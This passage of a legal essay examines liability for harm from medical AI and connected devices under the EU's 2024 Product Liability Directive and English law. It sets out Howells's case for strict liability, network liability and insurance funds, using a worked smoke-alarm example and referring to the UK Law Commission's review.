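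Recital 48 presents the rule as a way of "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". Under a full reversal, the patient would only have to show that the program read her scan and that she was harmed, and the company would have to prove the rest. Under Article 10(4), she loses if she cannot show that a defect and a causal link are likely. The Court of Justice had already eased proof under the 1985 directive in its 2017 *Sanofi Pasteur* judgment. A man had developed multiple sclerosis after a hepatitis B vaccination, and the Court let national judges infer a defect and a causal link from circumstantial evidence, though not automatically. The new directive goes further by requiring judges to apply the presumption once the claimant meets its conditions.

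The objection is most convincing where the company does not understand its program's decision either. Neither side can then prove why the program failed, so the side that bears the burden on that point is likely to lose, which is ordinarily the patient but is the company under the fifth presumption. There is good reason to put the loss on the company, because it chose to sell a system it could not explain and is better placed to test it. But the presumption does shift the burden in those cases, even if the patient has to show likelihood first.

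Another objection is that the directive does not define "excessive difficulties" or "likely", and leaves both to national judges case by case. Recital 48 treats "likely" as less than the high degree of probability that many courts normally require. In Ireland, however, claimants generally need only show that something is more likely than not, so the presumption may add little there unless "likely" sets an even lower standard. Courts in different countries could therefore decide similar cases differently. In The Guardian's *AI could make it harder to establish blame for medical failings* (2025), Michelle Mello of Stanford Law School thinks courts can resolve the legal issues around medical AI in general, but that inconsistent early decisions will raise costs for everyone involved.

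The Court of Justice can reduce these differences when national courts refer questions to it. Rimkutė argues that the directive's internal market aim favours uniform interpretation unless the text allows states to differ. Judges would still have to estimate the probability from the same incomplete evidence if "likely" meant a fixed percentage, though the test would look more certain.

Devenney and Howells do not mention disclosure or presumptions in their abstract, and their preference for strict liability does not show which side of this dispute they would take.

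## Howells's case for strict liability, network liability and insurance

Devenney and Howells compare four sets of rules for harm caused by medical AI: negligence, existing product liability law, the EU's amended version of that law, and a proposed strict regime for high-risk AI. The comparison leads them to prefer strict liability. They also want lawmakers to consider network liability and, as an "even more ambitious" option, insurance. Howells's earlier work gives some of the reasons.

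### Negligence

Suppose a junior doctor asks an AI system about a patient with chest pain, and the system wrongly advises sending the patient home. To succeed in negligence, the patient must show that someone owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the harm. The doctor may have acted reasonably, since the hospital told staff to use the system. It had matched specialists in tests, and it gave no reasons that anyone could check. The hospital may also have acted reasonably in buying it. The developer never dealt with the patient, so a court might find that it owed no duty of care. Even if it did, the patient would have to find a careless step somewhere in years of data collection, training and testing.

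Courts can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself. In the English case of *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a pedestrian, and the court treated the fall as evidence of negligence. A judge might reason the same way about a system that recommends a hundred times the normal dose. It is harder to infer carelessness from a missed heart attack, because good doctors and good systems both miss some.

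Negligence has the advantages of covering careless services as well as products and sparing a firm that did everything right. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, thinks English law can cope with AI. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce expects courts to adapt existing doctrines gradually, by analogy. The taskforce considers truly novel problems rare, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*. But this flexibility does little to help a patient who cannot identify a careless act, and it does not help a patient who was harmed even though everyone took care.

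### Howells's reasons for strict liability

In his 2019 article, Howells starts from the 1985 directive's stated aim of dividing the risks of modern technology fairly. He worries that makers of products such as automated cars, which need many users to succeed, will rush to market to gain a dominant position. Liability gives them a reason to be careful. He compares selling self-learning AI to releasing a substance without knowing how it will react. The producer knew that dangerous behaviour might develop, so it should bear the risk and can insure against it.

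He uses the same argument against the development risk defence. He says the defence would not seem to cover unforeseen behaviour by AI, because producers knew that AI could make wrong choices even if nobody could predict the particular mistake. This reading is generous to claimants. Every new medicine may have unknown side effects, so the defence would rarely apply if a general awareness of risk were enough to defeat it. Howells was writing about the 1985 directive, but under the 2024 directive the defence also depends on whether the defect could be discovered. A company could reply that knowing AI makes mistakes is different from being able to discover a particular one.

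Strict liability makes careful firms pay for some accidents they could not have prevented, and they may raise prices or keep useful products off the market. It also does not guarantee compensation, since the claimant must still prove a defect. Legal 500's *The Evolving Landscape of Product Liability Across the UK and EU* lists *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics* (2022) among the decisions that clarified the British test for a defect. The patient in that case lost because the evidence did not show that his metal-on-metal hip implant was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

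### A special rule for high-risk AI

The proposed regime for high-risk AI that Devenney and Howells mention in their abstract is probably the one that the European Parliament recommended in October 2020, though they do not identify it there. Parliament wanted the operators of high-risk AI systems to be strictly liable for any harm the systems caused. Operators included the business that used the system, such as a hospital, and the business that kept it running by supplying data and technical support. Both would have needed insurance. Parliament would have capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and some financial losses. Operators of other AI systems would have been liable only for fault, but would have had to prove that they took care. The Commission instead proposed what became the 2024 directive, together with the AI Liability Directive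 that it later withdrew.

Under Parliament's plan, a patient injured by a high-risk surgical robot would have had to show that the robot caused the injury, but not that it was defective. A single defect-based rule covers far more products but gives that patient less protection. Devenney and Howells do not say in their abstract whether they would keep the defect requirement.

The best argument for a single rule is that injured people's needs do not depend on how lawmakers classify a product. A patient burned by a scanner suffers the same injury whether its AI or a loose cable caused the burn, but under two regimes the lawyers would first have to argue about the cause. A list of high-risk uses can also miss dangerous products. In *AI and Consumers*, the introduction to a collection of essays, Howells notes that consumer applications are not on the high-risk register, though he can imagine autonomous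 cars or AI-engineered toys becoming lethal.

### When connected products fail together

Even under a single strict rule, an injured person has to work out whom to sue. Howells and Twigg-Flesner (2022) argue in *Interconnectivity and Liability* that "linear liability" can no longer deal with the interaction of AI and connected devices. They use the term for liability that follows a contract or runs from an injured person to a particular wrongdoer.

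A diabetic patient might use a glucose sensor, a dosing app and an insulin pump from three companies. If an update changes the unit in which the sensor reports its readings, the app could misread them and the pump could deliver the wrong dose. Each company can then say that its own product worked as designed and that the fault lay in the connection between the products. Howells and Twigg-Flesner want a more creative approach to liability, but not new values. They argue that using digital technology cannot justify lower liability than applies elsewhere.

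This goes further than Howells's 2019 view that existing rules needed only some clarification. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2026) reach a similar diagnosis in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*. They describe the development, deployment and use of AI as cooperation rather than separate stages, and explore shared responsibilities and fiduciary duties (duties to act in another person's interests) as ways to fill the gaps in liability.

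In *Consumers and AI*, an essay for the University of Galway, Howells explains network liability as a rule that lets the consumer sue any party in the chain and leaves the businesses to "fight out where the cost should lie". He presents it as a way to improve access to justice, since a consumer may be unable to tell whether the producer, the software developer or the supplier of data caused the defect.

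Howells also suggests making one party a "convenient insurer". Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the motor insurer pays people injured in accidents caused by automated vehicles, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Howells expects manufacturers to accept responsibility where the car is at fault, because otherwise their cars would become too expensive to insure. A general no-fault scheme would go further and pay regardless of whether anyone was liable.

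### Whom the directive makes liable

The European Parliament and Council chose a list of liable businesses instead of network liability. Article 8 starts with the manufacturer of the finished product, which is also liable for defective components, including software and related services, that were integrated into the product or connected to it within the manufacturer's control. The maker of the defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer.

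If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, a fulfilment service provider, such as a warehouse company that packs and dispatches the goods, is liable instead. A distributor is liable only if the injured person cannot identify a liable business in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month. The same applies to an online marketplace, but only if it leads an average consumer to believe that it supplies the product itself or controls the seller.

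When several businesses are liable for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can collect the whole sum from any one of them. The business that pays can seek a contribution from the others under national law. A third party's conduct does not reduce what the businesses owe the injured person. If a radiologist carelessly accepts a defective program's report, the developer still owes the patient full compensation.

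Under this system, businesses are jointly liable only once the claimant has shown that each one is liable, whereas network liability would make them liable because they belong to the group.

In *Taking EU Product Liability Law Seriously* (2023), Borghetti, a law professor in Paris, found the Commission's draft technically convincing but doubted that product liability law protects consumers effectively. Almost nobody seems to bring claims across borders under the 1985 directive, so people injured by a product from another country have no remedy in practice. He wanted suppliers and online platforms to be liable as a matter of principle, and he wanted lawmakers to reconsider the development risk defence and the ten-year limit for bodily injuries.

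The final directive adopts only part of what Howells argues for. Distributors and platforms are still liable only as a last resort, and the directive keeps the defence, although it extends the time limit for injuries that emerge slowly. A consumer in Galway who knows that a defective heater came from a Polish factory must still sue the factory, not the local shop. Network liability would let the consumer sue the shop if the shop counted as part of the chain.

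Service liability is another gap, which the subtitle of *The New Product Liability Directive 2024*, a 2025 article in the Journal of European Consumer and Market Law, lists among the directive's "missed updates or upgrades". Because most services remain outside the directive, a patient harmed by both a defective program and a hospital's careless use of it has a strict liability claim against the developer but must prove negligence or breach of contract against the hospital.

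### A smoke alarm that stays silent

Suppose a family uses a smoke alarm made up of a ceiling sensor, a cloud service and a phone app, each from a different company. The cloud service interprets the sensor's readings and tells the app when to sound the alarm. A fire starts and the app stays silent. The fire does €40,000 more damage to the house and its contents than it would have with a timely warning. The companies blame one another. An expert is sure that one of the three parts was defective, and puts the probability at 40% for the sensor, 35% for the cloud service and 25% for the app.

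In a negligence claim, the family loses if national law requires it to show that a particular company was more likely than not to blame, because the probability does not exceed 50% for any company. Even if the expert could identify the part that failed, the family would still have to prove carelessness.

The result under the directive depends on how the companies worked together. If the sensor maker sold the alarm as a complete product and agreed to the connections, it is liable for all three parts. The family need only show that the alarm as a whole was defective, and courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. The sensor maker pays €40,000 and can try to recover it from the company at fault, but given the expert's figures, it may be unable to prove which one was at fault. It cannot recover from a small software firm if it waived that right in their contract.

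If the family connected three independent products without the companies' agreement, no company is liable for defects in the others' products. The presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult would help the family only if a court accepted that a 40% probability made a defect in the sensor "likely", which is doubtful.

The last two rows of the table are illustrations, not schemes that Howells has proposed.

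| Rule | What the family must show | What it receives | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Which company was careless, and that this caused the damage | Probably nothing | The family |
| Directive, alarm sold as one product | That the alarm was defective and caused the damage | €40,000 | The sensor maker, unless it recovers from another company |
| Directive, three independent products | Which product was defective, and that this caused the damage | Probably nothing | The family |
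| Network liability | That the combined system failed and caused the damage | €40,000 from any of the three | By the expert's percentages: sensor maker €16,000, cloud company €14,000, app developer €10,000 |
| Insurance fund | That the alarm stayed silent and this caused the damage | €40,000 from the fund | Whoever finances the fund |

If 500,000 such alarms were in use and 25 failed each year with similar losses, the fund would need €1 million a year, or €2 per alarm, before administrative costs. In practice, the family's home insurer might pay first. The directive lets an insurer that takes over the family's rights bring the same claim, so the choice of rule also affects who ultimately pays for home insurance.

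### Problems with networks and funds

A network rule needs a test for membership. The three companies in the example clearly belong, but the phone's maker, the broadband provider and the shop also helped the alarm work. Membership could depend on an agreement to connect the products, but the directive already covers most such cases. A test based on profit from the combined system would cover more businesses, though it might include some with no influence over safety. In his 2019 article, Howells suggested viewing online platforms and the businesses that sell through them as part of a connected network. In medicine, the hardest question is whether the hospital belongs. If it does, it could be liable for a developer's mistake that no doctor could have noticed.

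Careful firms would sometimes pay for careless ones. If the app developer went bankrupt, the other companies would cover its €10,000 share, so the sensor maker would pay about €21,300 in total and the cloud company about €18,700. The usual justification is that the companies chose their partners and can demand insurance from them, while the family could do neither. This is persuasive where the companies agreed to work together, but much weaker where a customer connected products whose makers had never heard of one another.

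The companies might not divide the cost fairly either. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised the freedom of powerful AI developers to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Article 15 of the directive stops businesses from limiting their liability to the injured person by contract, but it does not generally stop them from shifting the cost among themselves. A network rule with the same gap would protect the family but could still leave a small app developer paying for a large cloud company's mistake.

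An insurance fund avoids the problem of network membership, but someone must finance it. A levy on each alarm puts the cost on manufacturers and their customers, while public funding puts it on taxpayers. Article 8(5) already allows states to compensate people through such schemes, preferably without public revenue, but only when nobody can be held liable or the liable businesses are insolvent or have ceased to exist. A fund that paid first in every case would need separate legislation. The motor insurance model is also hard to copy, because it relies on insurance that drivers must already have, and there is no general requirement to insure apps or medical software.

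The fund's effect on safety depends on how it charges manufacturers. If every manufacturer pays €2 per alarm, one that halves its failure rate pays no less. The fund could charge unsafe manufacturers more or recover money from those at fault, but it would then have to investigate causes, which is the expense it was meant to spare the family. It would still be better able to investigate than a family. If the same cloud company appeared in 20 of the year's 25 failures, the fund could use that pattern to find a defect that no family could prove alone.

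Medical claims would remain difficult even with a fund, because someone would still have to separate the harm done by a missed diagnosis from the harm done by the disease.

### The British review

Devenney and Howells criticise the UK as "hamstrung by Brexit", with no real vision for consumer law and no plan for gaining the competitive advantages that Brexit was supposed to bring. In 2021 the Law Commission tentatively suggested a project on product liability and emerging technology, then decided the time was not right. The government later spoke of modernising the law, but mentioned only the possibility of including software and taking AI into account when assessing defects. Howells had been more complimentary in 2019, when he called Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 innovative and described its influence on EU rules for digital content.

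The review that began in September 2025 has since gone well beyond those two ideas. According to the Law Commission's *Product liability* page, consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027, and the final report should follow late in 2027. The Commission provisionally proposes to cover software, AI systems and the design features of social media platforms. Online marketplaces and fulfilment companies could also be liable under its proposals, and the existing defences would remain, updated for digital products.

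It also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. If risk-sharing means dividing a loss whose cause nobody can prove, it could help someone like the smoke alarm's owner, who would otherwise recover nothing. But if the injured person had to bear part of the loss, the mechanism would differ from Howells's version of network liability, in which the consumer could recover from any business in the chain and the businesses would share the loss among themselves.
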